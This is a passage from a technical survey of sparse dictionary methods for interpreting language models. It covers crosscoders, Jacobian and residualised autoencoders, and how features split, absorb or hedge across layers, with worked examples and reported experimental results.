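where D is the concatenation of all the feature's decoder directions and C is a constant. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts active features once their activations are large. Because the norm is the concatenated one, writing to one more layer adds little to the penalty, which makes it cheap for a feature to write directly to a distant layer and skip the steps in between.

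The transcoders had between 300,000 and 10 million features for the 18-layer model, and up to 30 million for Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP outputs with the transcoders' predictions and ran the network. With the largest transcoder on the 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of a diverse set of prompts. They chose prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, which excluded the easiest predictions. At every size they compared, the cross-layer version did better than ordinary transcoders with the same total number of features. Neither kind replaces the attention sublayers, so the dictionary doesn't include the computation that attention uses to select information from other tokens.

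### Anthropic's 18-layer experiment

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at all 18 layers of a model and compared it with 18 separate sparse autoencoders. They normalised each layer's activations and used the same penalty weight throughout. For each training budget, they varied the number of features and training steps to find the best combination. They call the work preliminary and ask readers to treat it like results shown at a lab meeting.

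Whether a crosscoder takes more computation to train than separate dictionaries for each layer depends on the size of those dictionaries. A crosscoder with 180,000 features has 180,000 encoder vectors and 180,000 decoder directions at each of the 18 layers, so training it takes as much computation as training 18 separate dictionaries with 180,000 features each on the same tokens. If the separate dictionaries have 10,000 features each, the total number of features is equal, but the crosscoder takes 18 times as much computation.

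With the total number of features held equal, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that much of the structure in different layers is redundant, so one crosscoder feature can replace several features. However, the crosscoder needed about twice as much training computation to reach the same loss at large budgets.

The crosscoder's largest advantage was lower reconstruction error for a given L0 over the whole model. This is partly because a variable present at all 18 layers adds 1 to the crosscoder's L0 but 18 to the total for the separate dictionaries, even if each of those dictionaries represents it perfectly. The crosscoder gives a shorter description of the model's activations, but this doesn't show that each merged feature corresponds to one variable in the network.

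In principle, researchers could get the same shorter description by training separate dictionaries and then grouping features that are active on the same tokens. Lindsey and colleagues expect randomness in training to make this difficult in practice, and describe the crosscoder as building the grouping into training. When the grouping is built in, agreement between layers is no longer independent evidence, as is also the case with shared weights.

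The researchers tried restricting each feature to a window of K consecutive layers, which might have saved computation. The loss improved fairly steadily as K grew from 1, which gives a separate dictionary for each layer, to all 18 layers, and no window size stood out as the best compromise. A windowed crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller unrestricted one trained with the same computation.

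A weakly causal crosscoder used computation slightly less efficiently than separate dictionaries and slightly more efficiently than the acausal crosscoder. It needed three to four times as many features as the acausal crosscoder to perform equally well. Most of its computation is in the decoder, so Lindsey and colleagues think that skipping inactive features there might make it more efficient than separate dictionaries.

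### Gradual norms and drifting directions

The decoder norms measure how strongly a crosscoder feature writes to each layer. In a random sample of 50 features from the 18-layer model, most had norms that peaked at one layer. For some features, the norms dropped suddenly on either side of the peak, but for many they declined gradually and were still substantial at most or all of the layers.

Decoder norms would rise gradually if several layers built a variable together. Lindsey and colleagues point out that they could also rise because one layer produces the variable and the next amplifies it. A third explanation is possible because a feature's decoder norms are the same for every token. Suppose a variable enters the stream at layer 5 on half of its tokens and at layer 6 on the rest, and its crosscoder feature is equally active on all of them. The decoder direction that minimizes squared error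 at layer 5 is then half as long as the one at layer 6. The norms therefore rise over two layers, even though the variable appears in full at a single layer on each token.

A crosscoder feature's decoder direction can also change from layer to layer, which is called feature drift. Lindsey and colleagues found that some features kept a fairly stable direction wherever their norm was large, while others persisted through the whole model but changed direction rapidly. Most directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even between layers where the feature had a large norm. The researchers take this drift as a sign that the residual stream is not simply passing these features along unchanged.

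A crosscoder feature's decoder direction can drift across layers because of ordinary additions to the residual stream. If the stream represents "blue" in one direction and an MLP adds a perpendicular vector half as long whenever "blue" is present, the combined direction turns by about 27°. A few such additions can turn it a long way. But the added vector might instead represent a separate variable that the network derives from "blue" and uses differently. If the two variables occur on the same tokens, one crosscoder feature can cover both cases, so drift in its decoder direction does not by itself show that a single variable has changed direction.

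### Features before and after an MLP

To look at a single step of the computation, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream just before an MLP and on the output of that MLP. Its encoder read only the stream before the MLP, while its decoder reconstructed both. An ordinary transcoder would reconstruct only the output. For each feature, they compared the two decoder norms:

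relative norm = ‖d(after)‖ / (‖d(before)‖ + ‖d(after)‖)

The features formed three clear clusters. Those near 0 wrote only to the stream before the MLP, those near 1 wrote only to the MLP's output, and those in the middle wrote to both. Lindsey and colleagues interpret the cluster near 1 as features that the MLP newly computes. An earlier feature's contribution to a new feature can be estimated by multiplying the earlier feature's activation by the dot product of its decoder direction and the new feature's encoder vector. One feature in the MLP's output activated on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs were features for particular words of this kind.

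The penalty affects how clearly such clusters separate. This crosscoder used the sum of decoder norms, and one trained on the same activations with the concatenated norm could leave more features near the middle.

The middle cluster may also explain drift. For features with a relative norm between 0.3 and 0.7, the decoder directions before and after the MLP were positively related on average, but only weakly, and the relation varied a lot between features. The MLP seems to pass on many variables in a different direction, and adding its output to the stream would turn their directions from layer to layer.

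### Crosscoders with shared factors and masked layers

A feature that writes to many layers need not depend on information from many layers. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured the two separately. Their norm coherence is the sum of a feature's decoder norms divided by the largest of them. For functional coherence, they set one layer's activation to zero in the encoder's input and recorded the average relative change in the feature's activation. Doing this for each layer in turn gives one change S(l) per layer:

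functional coherence = (S(1) + … + S(L)) / largest S(l)

Norm coherence and functional coherence both run from 1, when everything depends on one layer, to L, the number of layers, when all layers count equally. For a standard crosscoder on eight layers of Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged above 7, while functional coherence averaged about 2. Demou and colleagues conclude that standard crosscoders largely fail to learn cross-layer features.

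The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. Every feature in a weakly causal crosscoder reads from a single layer, so its functional coherence is exactly 1, but it may still correctly reconstruct a variable that persists through all the later layers. When neighbouring layers contain nearly the same information, an encoder can detect a feature by reading only one of them. The low coherence does show that researchers can't use decoder norms to tell where a crosscoder detects a feature.

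Demou and colleagues made two changes to the crosscoder. The first replaced its independent weights for each layer with a tensor factorisation. Each weight is the trace of a product of three small matrices, one for the coordinate of the activation vector, one for the feature and one for the layer. All features share the same matrix for a given layer, so their weights can no longer vary independently across layers.

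The second change was to mask layers during training. For each token, the encoder receives zeros instead of a given layer's activation with probability p, but the crosscoder still has to reconstruct every layer's original activation. With eight layers and p = 0.05, at least one layer is missing on about 34% of tokens. A feature that reads from only one layer disappears whenever that layer is masked, which increases the reconstruction error. Features that can draw on several layers avoid this increase.

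The experiments covered eight points in the middle of each of four language models, with 16,384 features per dictionary. On Pythia-410M, making both changes roughly doubled average functional coherence, but making either one alone barely affected it. The modified crosscoders had about 25–50% lower mean squared error than the standard crosscoder across the four models. The researchers also tested how well small numbers of features could classify text, such as by news topic or programming language. The table gives the average F1, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 100, over six such tasks.

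| Model | Separate dictionaries | Standard crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The factorised crosscoder did best on every model without masking. Masking increased functional coherence but lowered F1, so higher coherence can't explain the better classification. The standard crosscoder also slightly outperformed separate dictionaries on GPT-2 small, so the failure Demou and colleagues describe did not always affect classification.

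They also asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge whether each feature represented a concept or a surface pattern such as digits or closing brackets. The standard crosscoders had 128 to 405 conceptual features each, while the factorised and masked ones had 1,195 to 3,319. The factorised and masked crosscoders also had more surface features on three of the four models. Demou and colleagues warn that the judge does not always distinguish the two types reliably. Each result in the main comparisons also comes from a single training run.

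Masking also creates a problem for research on adjacent layers. The crosscoder has to infer the masked layer from the others, so training favours whatever the other layers can predict. A variable that the network creates at the masked layer and soon erases is hard to recover this way. Higher functional coherence is therefore partly a product of the training, and researchers would need other evidence that the network itself spreads a variable over those layers.

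### Penalising connections between two dictionaries

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, kept separate dictionaries but added a term for the connections between them. They trained one TopK dictionary on an MLP's input and one on its output. Decoding the first dictionary's features, running the MLP and encoding the result with the second dictionary gives a function from upstream activations to downstream activations. The derivative J(i,j) is the rate at which downstream feature i changes with upstream feature j, and the table of all these derivatives is called the Jacobian. The training loss is

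loss = error on input + error on output + (λ/k²)·(sum of |J(i,j)| over all i and j)

Both errors are mean squared errors, and TopK keeps the features sparse. The last term is an L1 penalty on the connections. With λ = 0, the two dictionaries train independently.

With 32,000 features in each dictionary, the Jacobian for one token has about a billion entries. But TopK leaves only k features active on each side, so at most k² entries can be non-zero, or 1,024 for k = 32. Farnik and colleagues derived a direct formula for these entries. For an MLP made up of neurons n, it amounts to

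J(i,j) = sum over n of [e(i)·out(n)] × slope(n) × [in(n)·d(j)]

Here in(n) is the vector through which the neuron reads the MLP's input, out(n) is the vector it writes to the output, and slope(n) is the slope of its activation function on that token. Each term therefore multiplies the upstream feature's effect on the neuron by the neuron's effect on the downstream feature. On Pythia-70M, training a Jacobian pair took 72 minutes and training one ordinary dictionary took 33, so the pair took only about 9% longer than two ordinary dictionaries would.

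Farnik and colleagues tested the method on three Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters. For well-chosen values of λ, the pairs had far fewer large derivatives than ordinary dictionaries, with only slightly worse reconstruction and similar interpretability scores. When λ was too high, reconstruction became worse, almost entirely in the output dictionary. The researchers do not explain why.

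A derivative only describes small changes, so they also checked larger ones. They subtracted 1 from an upstream activation (the median was 2.5) and measured the change in a downstream feature. In 97.7% of the pairs, the change was almost exactly the size the derivative predicted. Most of the exceptions had a derivative near zero but a large change, typically because the intervention switched the downstream feature off. The Jacobian pairs behaved more linearly than ordinary dictionaries, so the training probably contributed some of this regularity.

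Sparse connections do not guarantee that the features are the right ones. Suppose the upstream dictionary represents a blue circle with the features "blue" and "circle", and the MLP passes both through unchanged. A downstream dictionary with the same two features has two connections of strength 1, for a total of 2. A downstream dictionary limited to one active feature can instead use the composite "blue circle", with an encoder vector equal to its decoder direction. This dictionary reconstructs the token exactly with two connections of strength 0.707, for a total of 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower for the composite in this example, even if the network never uses it. It is some reassurance that the penalty produced much sparser connections in trained networks than in randomly initialised ones.

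The method is hard to extend from an MLP to a whole transformer layer. Attention lets a downstream feature depend on upstream features at every earlier token. In a text of 2,048 tokens with 32 active features each, the 32 downstream features at the last token have about 2.1 million possible connections, compared with 1,024 within an MLP. The attention weights also depend on the upstream features, so the short formula for MLPs no longer applies. The residual stream carries every upstream direction past both sublayers, which mixes connections that the layer computes with those that exist only because a feature persists.

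*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) avoids part of the problem by taking the Jacobian of a whole layer of Pythia-70M at one token position, holding fixed the information that attention reads from earlier positions. This Jacobian includes the residual path and the MLP but leaves out the effects of upstream features at earlier tokens. Even for MLPs alone, the formula from Farnik and colleagues covers only the older design used in GPT-2 and Pythia. Most recent language models use gated MLPs, which would need a new derivation, though Farnik and colleagues expect that to be fairly easy.

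### Training on what the previous layer does not predict

Separately trained dictionaries may spend much of their capacity on information that the residual stream simply carries forward. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *RESAE*, remove the predictable part of an activation before training the later dictionary. They call the result a residualised sparse autoencoder, or ReSAE. For two consecutive layers p and q in a chosen subset, the method has four steps:

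1. Fit an affine map, which is a matrix A plus a constant vector s, so that A·h(p) + s predicts h(q) as well as possible.
2. Subtract the prediction to get the remainder r = h(q) − A·h(p) − s.
3. Rescale the remainder to a standard size and train the dictionary for layer q on it.
4. Reconstruct the full activation as ĥ(q) = A·ĥ(p) + s + r̂, where ĥ(p) is the reconstruction at the earlier layer and r̂ is the dictionary's output after undoing the rescaling.

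Poduval and colleagues fitted the affine maps on 500,000 tokens, then trained each dictionary independently. They trained the dictionary for the first layer in the subset on ordinary activations with their average subtracted.

On Pythia-1.4B, they compared ReSAEs with ordinary dictionaries of 65,536 features, using BatchTopK with k between 40 and 320. The ReSAEs explained 0.780 to 0.864 of the variance in the original activations, compared with 0.823 to 0.902 for ordinary dictionaries. One reason for this is that errors carry over from one layer to the next. Subtracting the reconstruction from the original activation gives

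error at q = A·(error at p) + error on the remainder

so a later reconstruction is affected by all the earlier dictionaries as well as its own. The remainder is also harder to reconstruct, and the ReSAEs explained only 0.696 to 0.832 of its variance.

The ReSAEs explained less variance, but their decoder directions were less redundant. Poduval and colleagues measured redundancy by the mean maximum cosine similarity among the decoder directions themselves. The ReSAEs had the lower value at every k. The difference was largest at k = 80, where the value was 0.189 for the ReSAEs and 0.222 for the ordinary dictionaries. Both values are low, so the typical feature was far from a duplicate even in the ordinary dictionaries. The ReSAEs also often preserved the network's predictions better when their reconstructions replaced the activations at several layers at once.

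Poduval and colleagues describe the remainder as the information that is new at a layer, but subtracting a linear prediction can also remove something the network has just computed. Suppose every token is a blue thing, a circle or a blue circle, and "blue" and "circle" are each 0 or 1. If the network computes "blue circle" between the two layers and writes it in a new direction, its value on these tokens is exactly "blue" + "circle" − 1. An affine map can predict this perfectly, so none of the new variable is left in the remainder. If we add tokens that are neither blue nor circles, and all four kinds are equally common, the prediction is no longer perfect but still captures two thirds of the new variable's variance.

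The map A also hides replacements. If a layer erases v and writes t on the same tokens, A can learn to turn v into t, so the later dictionary does not need a feature for t. A missing feature in a ReSAE therefore does not show that the network left the earlier layer's variables unchanged.

Poduval and colleagues tested layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B and layers spaced 4, 6 or 8 apart in Gemma 2 9B, but no adjacent layers. In Gemma, the affine map explained more of the later activation when the layers were closer together. Between adjacent layers, the remainder would probably be smaller still, and rescaling it to a standard size would magnify it, including any errors in the fitted map.

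## Dictionary features that split, merge or absorb one another

As the "blue circle" example showed, a wrong dictionary can have a lower loss than the right one, even at a single layer. The errors in a trained dictionary depend on its width (its number of features), its L0 and how often concepts occur together in the text, so dictionaries for neighbouring layers can be wrong in different ways.

### Splitting

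In splitting, a wider dictionary replaces one general feature with several specific ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an early example from base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A small dictionary had one base64 feature, while a larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded plain text.

Training for sparsity encourages this, as it did for "blue circle". If the dictionary has a general "punctuation mark" feature, a comma needs a second active feature to distinguish it from other punctuation. A wide enough dictionary can instead store "punctuation mark and comma" as one direction. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that the general feature may then disappear, and its direction remain only as a component of the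 specific features' decoder directions.

Some splits do little harm. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a Gemma Scope dictionary with separate features for tokens starting with "l" and with "L". They counted a split when adding one more feature to a classifier trained on the activations of only k features raised its F1 score by over 0.03. Sparser dictionaries had more splits. If only the dictionary at layer l+1 makes the split, its two features together still cover roughly the same tokens as the single upstream feature, so a researcher can avoid mistaking the split for a new distinction in the network by comparing the tokens.

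### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature stays in the dictionary but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. In a simple example, p is the direction for "starts with S", c is the direction for the word "short", and the two are perpendicular unit vectors. If nothing else is represented, the activation on "sun" is p and the activation on "short" is p + c. The direction c never occurs without p, because "short" always starts with S.

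| Dictionary | General feature | Specific feature | Active on "short" | L1 cost on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | encoder p, decoder p | encoder c, decoder c | 2 | 2 |
| Absorbed | encoder p − c, decoder p | encoder √2·c, decoder (p + c)/√2 | 1 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both tokens exactly. In the dictionary with absorption, the general feature has activation 1 on "sun" and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short", where the specific feature supplies both p and c. The specific feature's decoder direction has a cosine of 0.71 with p and with c. The general feature's decoder direction is still exactly p, so inspecting it does not reveal the missing activation on "short". Unlike the composite "blue circle", absorption does not require an extra dictionary feature.

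Training can move from the first dictionary to the second in small steps. Chanin and colleagues give the general feature the encoder vector p − δc and the specific feature the decoder direction c + δp, with δ running from 0 (separate) to 1 (absorbed). Reconstruction is exact for every δ, and the activations on "short" sum to 2 − δ, which falls as δ rises. If we keep the decoder directions at length 1, the sum becomes (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which also falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41.

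They then trained dictionaries with four features on artificial data containing four perpendicular directions. When the directions occurred independently, training recovered all four. When one direction occurred only alongside another, the feature for the first absorbed the second, more general direction. Varying the strength of the general direction made the absorption partial, so the general feature still activated, but at 0.22, for example, instead of 1. Absorption also occurred in a BatchTopK dictionary, although its loss has no L1 term, because absorption frees one of the k places for reconstructing something else.

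The "short" example is a real case from a dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 59. Feature 6510 identified tokens starting with S fairly well, with an F1 of 0.81, but on "short" it was inactive and feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word, was active instead. The researchers compared both features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a token's first letter from activations. Feature 1085's cosine similarity with the probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but its activation on "short" was about five times feature 6510's usual level. It therefore added about as much of the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510 usually does.

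Setting feature 1085 to zero damaged the network's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than zeroing any other feature did. When the researchers first removed the probe direction from feature 1085, zeroing the feature no longer had a significant effect. The network was evidently using p, which this dictionary had absorbed into its feature for "short". The cosine of 0.12 shows that the worked example makes matching features by direction look too easy. The example's cosine is 0.71 because it gives p and c equal length, and a real absorbing feature may fall far below the 0.7 that Delisle and Tan require for a match.

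To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues counted tokens where the probe classified the letter correctly, all the main features for that letter were inactive, and one other feature was clearly responsible for the network's answer. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. The count is probably too low, since it misses partial absorption and cases where several features are jointly responsible. They also stopped counting at layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B because attention moves the letter information to a later token around layer 18, after which removing a feature at the original token has little effect.

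### The word "short" at two layers

Suppose the layer between two dictionaries adds nothing on these tokens, so that p and c pass through unchanged. Suppose also that the dictionary at layer l shows absorption and the one at layer l+1 does not. On "short", the general feature is then inactive at layer l and active at layer l+1, as if the network had just computed the first letter.

By the estimate given earlier (activation times dot product), the contribution of "short" at layer l to "starts with S" at layer l+1 is

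√2 × [(p + c)/√2]·p = 1

This accounts for the whole downstream activation. A diagram would therefore show the network recognising a word and then deriving its first letter, which is a believable account of spelling. On "sun", the general feature links to itself.

If instead the downstream dictionary absorbs the general feature, that feature seems to vanish on the word "short" between the layers. The upstream "starts with S" feature contributes p·(p − c) = 1 to the downstream "starts with S" feature, and the upstream "short" feature contributes c·(p − c) = −1. The diagram therefore shows "short" inhibiting "starts with S", although the network has again only passed both directions along.

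Removing features does not easily expose the error. Deleting the absorbed feature at layer l removes both p and c from the stream, which switches off "starts with S" at layer l+1 and harms the network's spelling. This confirms that the network uses p but doesn't show where it computed p. A linear probe for the first letter at each layer is more informative, because on "short" it would detect p already present at layer l.

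When both dictionaries absorb the first-letter feature into the "short" feature, "short" in one layer links only to "short" in the next. The diagram is then sparser than the correct one, with one link instead of two, but it omits the first-letter feature.

Chanin and colleagues saw no obvious trend in the overall absorption rate by layer, but the letters affected varied widely between dictionaries. Dictionaries from two neighbouring layers can therefore have similar absorption rates even if the letters affected are quite different. The researchers did not follow individual words from one layer to the next.

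### Hedging

Wide dictionaries absorb more, but a dictionary too narrow to represent every model feature has a different problem: it tends to mix correlated features into the same latent. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) traced this to the reconstruction error, not to sparsity.

Suppose a dictionary has room for "starts with S" but not for "short", and that (unrealistically) one S-word in five is "short". The feature is active at 1 on all these words and adds p + αc to the reconstruction. Its average squared error is

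0.8·α² + 0.2·(1 − α)²

The error is 0.2 with the correct direction, α = 0, and falls to its minimum of 0.16 at α = 0.2. The best feature by this measure is therefore slightly wrong on every word, because that gives a lower average error than being right on four words and missing c entirely on the fifth.

Chanin and colleagues trained a one-feature dictionary on artificial data with the same proportions. In both the encoder and the decoder, the feature's cosine similarity with the specific direction was about a quarter of its cosine similarity with the general one. In absorption, by contrast, the general feature's encoder changes but its decoder direction stays correct.

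Hedging also requires only correlation, whereas full absorption requires one concept to imply another. When two concepts were negatively correlated, the feature picked up a negative component of the missing one. A stronger L1 penalty could remove a positive component if the missing concept also occurred alone, because responding to it then required extra activations, which the penalty discourages. It did not help with the negative component or when one concept implied the other. A dictionary large enough to represent both concepts learned them correctly despite their correlation.

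For real networks, the researchers added 64 new features to a trained dictionary and continued training. They also trained the original dictionary for equally long on the same tokens. If an old feature had been hedging, its decoder direction should lose its component along another direction once that direction gets a feature of its own. The researchers measured how much of the change in the old decoder directions lay along the new ones, and subtracted the same measurement for random directions.

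Dictionaries trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B showed hedging at every width tested, from 128 to 65,536 features, though it was much worse at 4,096 features and below. When a single feature was added to a dictionary of 8,192, it came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the most of the new feature's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets.

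Hedging can make a feature appear to change direction between adjacent layers. Suppose the first dictionary has a feature for "short" and the second does not. The decoder direction for "starts with S" is then p at the first layer and p + 0.2c at the second, where c is the direction for "short". If p and c are perpendicular unit vectors, the cosine between the two decoder directions is still 0.98. But if the second feature mixes in 25 such directions, all perpendicular to one another and each with weight 0.2, the cosine falls to 0.71, even though the network has not rotated the feature.

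### The wrong number of active features

Even a dictionary that is wide enough will mix features if its L0 is too low. If four model features are present and the dictionary can activate only three of its own, the reconstruction error falls when each of those three also includes a little of the model features that usually occur with it.

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features. The smallest test used five features, with an average of two present at a time. Training with L0 set to 2 recovered all five exactly. The researchers then started a second dictionary at the correct solution and trained it with L0 set to 1.8. One of the five features was correlated with the other four, and training moved the dictionary away from the correct solution by mixing that feature into the entries for the other four.

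A larger test had 50 features with 11 present on average. At an L0 of 5, every dictionary feature was mixed, while at 18 some were mixed but many remained correct. At an L0 of 5, the trained dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the dictionary containing the true features. Researchers commonly rank training methods by reconstruction error at a given L0, which in this test would place the correct dictionary below the mixed one. Dictionaries that began at an L0 of 20 and moved to 11 learned the right features, but those that began at 2 did not fully recover from the low start.

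In a real network, nobody knows the true L0. To estimate it, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions, which rises when many features share a component. On artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with dictionaries of 32,768 features, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Small sets of features also classified text best at around that L0. Many published dictionaries have an L0 below 100, so their features may be badly mixed.

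The figure of 200 is rough. The minimum was broad in one of the Gemma layers, and the researchers recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. An L0 of 750 seemed too high for some features and too low for others. The best L0 also varied in the earlier work on first letters. The cleanest features came from dictionaries with an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest values. Different dictionaries and tasks may explain part of the gap between these values and 200, but a single L0 is unlikely to suit every feature.

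Giving both layers the same L0, as advised, removes one source of difference between the dictionaries but doesn't make either one correct. If L0 is too low at both layers, features in both dictionaries tend to mix in the same related concepts, because those concepts occur together on the same tokens at either layer. The mixed features can then match well across layers, which can be mistaken for evidence that they are correct.

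### No final dictionary size

Even if narrow dictionaries hedge and wide ones split and absorb, a width in between might give the true list of features. Leask and colleagues used two techniques to look for such a width. They used eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and two Gemma Scope dictionaries.

The first technique, stitching, moves features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. If adding a feature lowers the error, it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks, and Leask and colleagues call it novel. If adding it raises the error, it duplicates information that the smaller dictionary already covers, so it can only replace its counterparts there. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified features by their highest decoder cosine similarity with any feature in the smaller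 dictionary, using a cut-off of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma.

Adding the novel features and then swapping the others in groups expanded the dictionary step by step from 768 features to 12,288, and on average the error fell at each step. Bussmann and colleagues cite the same work as finding that only about a third of the features are novel when a dictionary's width doubles. The rest describe similar information more sparsely. Some of these remaining features resembled several features in the smaller dictionary at once, so they were combinations, not splits.

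Unmatched features therefore turn up in real dictionaries trained on the same activations, as they did in the "blue circle" example.

The second technique, the meta-SAE, is a small sparse autoencoder trained on another's decoder directions. It approximates each direction as a sum of a few more basic ones. It split a feature for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others, and many of these parts resembled features from smaller dictionaries. Leask and colleagues conclude that small dictionaries are incomplete and that the features of large ones are often not basic units. They recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

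Stitching provides stronger evidence than meta-SAEs because it is based on reconstructing the network's activations. A meta-SAE works only on decoder directions, so it can't rule out that the network uses "Einstein" as a separate variable and stores it close to related concepts.

### What the remedies cost

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, train several dictionaries inside one another. The smallest uses the first m₁ features, the next uses the first m₂, and so on, and each has to reconstruct the activation without the features that come later. The loss adds up their errors:

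loss = ‖x − x̂(m₁)‖² + ‖x − x̂(m₂)‖² + … + ‖x − x̂(M)‖²

Suppose the smallest dictionary contains "starts with S" but not "short". If the general feature switches off on "short", the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. If the feature stays on, the error is 1. Absorption therefore increases the smallest dictionary's error by 1, which can outweigh the benefit of having one fewer activation.

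Bussmann and colleagues found that a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder recovered the true features from artificial data on which a standard one showed feature absorption. On Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka version had much less absorption and its decoder directions were less similar to one another, but it reconstructed activations slightly less accurately and took somewhat longer to train.

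The larger problem is hedging. The smallest dictionary is narrow, so it can lower its error further by mixing some of c into "starts with S". Absorption subtracts c from the general feature's encoder and hedging adds it, so in *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues suggest making the two distortions partly cancel by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. With five nested sizes from 128 to 32,768 on Gemma 2 2B, a factor of about 0.75 per level, which gives the smallest dictionary a weight of 0.75⁴, or 0.32, produced better results than either a standard or an ordinary Matryoshka dictionary on three measures, including classification with few features. One measure of how well an unwanted correlation can be removed improved with higher factors instead, and Chanin and colleagues could not explain why. They also show that one weight per level can't always balance absorption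 and hedging for every feature.

Nesting also does not make training repeatable, which is a drawback when comparing layers. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the same useful features may not reappear in another run or at another sparsity level. Two nested dictionaries for neighbouring layers may therefore have less feature absorption but still learn different features.

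*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) uses the meta-SAE during training rather than as a diagnostic. A small second dictionary is trained alongside the main one to reconstruct its decoder directions. Each direction d(j) adds a penalty exp(−‖d(j) − d̂(j)‖²/σ²), where d̂(j) is the second dictionary's reconstruction and σ² controls how quickly the penalty falls as the reconstruction error grows. The penalty is near 1 for a direction that is easy to build from shared parts and near 0 for one that is not. If the second dictionary has learned p and c, the direction (p + c)/√2 therefore receives a high penalty.

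On layer 20 of GPT-2 large, with 20,480 features in the main dictionary and 1,800 in the second, the best setting reduced the average correlation between features' activity by 7.5%. A language model's average score for the reliability of the feature descriptions rose from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance. However, squared error rose by 9.3%, and replacing the layer's activations with the reconstruction increased the network's loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary dictionary. The description score also rose on Gemma 2 9B, but Levinson calls the Gemma results tentative because training had not fully converged.

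These gains are small, and only 51.6% of matched features had a higher description score than before. In one of Levinson's examples, an ordinary feature for "too" scored 0.727. The new method replaced it with a feature for "too hot", which scored 0.681, and one for "me too", which scored 0.174. Levinson did not measure absorption, so we don't know whether the penalty would restore the "starts with S" feature on "short".

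At the highest penalty weight, correlations rose by about 3% instead of falling, although Levinson describes the effect as growing steadily with the weight. The paper's explanation is that too strong a penalty forces directions apart even where their overlap reflects real structure in the data. If a network does store "Einstein" close to "scientist", a dictionary trained with this penalty would have to misplace one of them to lower its loss.

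## Dictionary features that change with the random seed

Because of splitting, absorption and hedging, many different dictionaries have nearly the same loss. The random starting weights partly determine which one a training run reaches. Researchers measure this effect by training several dictionaries on one layer with the same text and settings, changing only the random seed, which sets those weights. The network is the same in every run, so any difference between the dictionaries comes from training.

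### Running the test

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Train two dictionaries on the same layer and the same tokens, from different seeds.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every decoder direction in the first dictionary and every decoder direction in the second.
3. Match the features. Their numbering is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one dictionary has no special relation to feature 12 in the other.
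4. Count the features whose match has a cosine of at least 0.7. Their share of the dictionary is the cross-seed sharing rate.

Two matching methods are common. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature with the most similar one in the other dictionary, even if several features share a partner. One-to-one matching uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing that has the highest total cosine and uses every feature once. Suppose one dictionary has "blue", "circle" and the composite "blue circle", and the other has "blue", "circle" and an unrelated perpendicular feature. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs the composite with "blue" or "circle" at a cosine of 0.707, so all three features count as shared. One-to-one matching pairs the composite with the unrelated feature, so only two features count as shared.

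Comparing decoder directions alone can hide differences in when features activate. A "starts with S" feature that has lost two words to absorption has the decoder direction p and the encoder vector p − c₁ − c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the directions for the two words. Compared with an intact "starts with S" feature, its decoder has a cosine of 1, but its encoder has a cosine of only 0.58. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, would reject this pair because they match encoders and decoders separately and count a feature as shared only if both matchings give the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both this strict count and the looser decoder-only one. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) matches features by decoder and then correlates their activations,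 which compares their behaviour directly.

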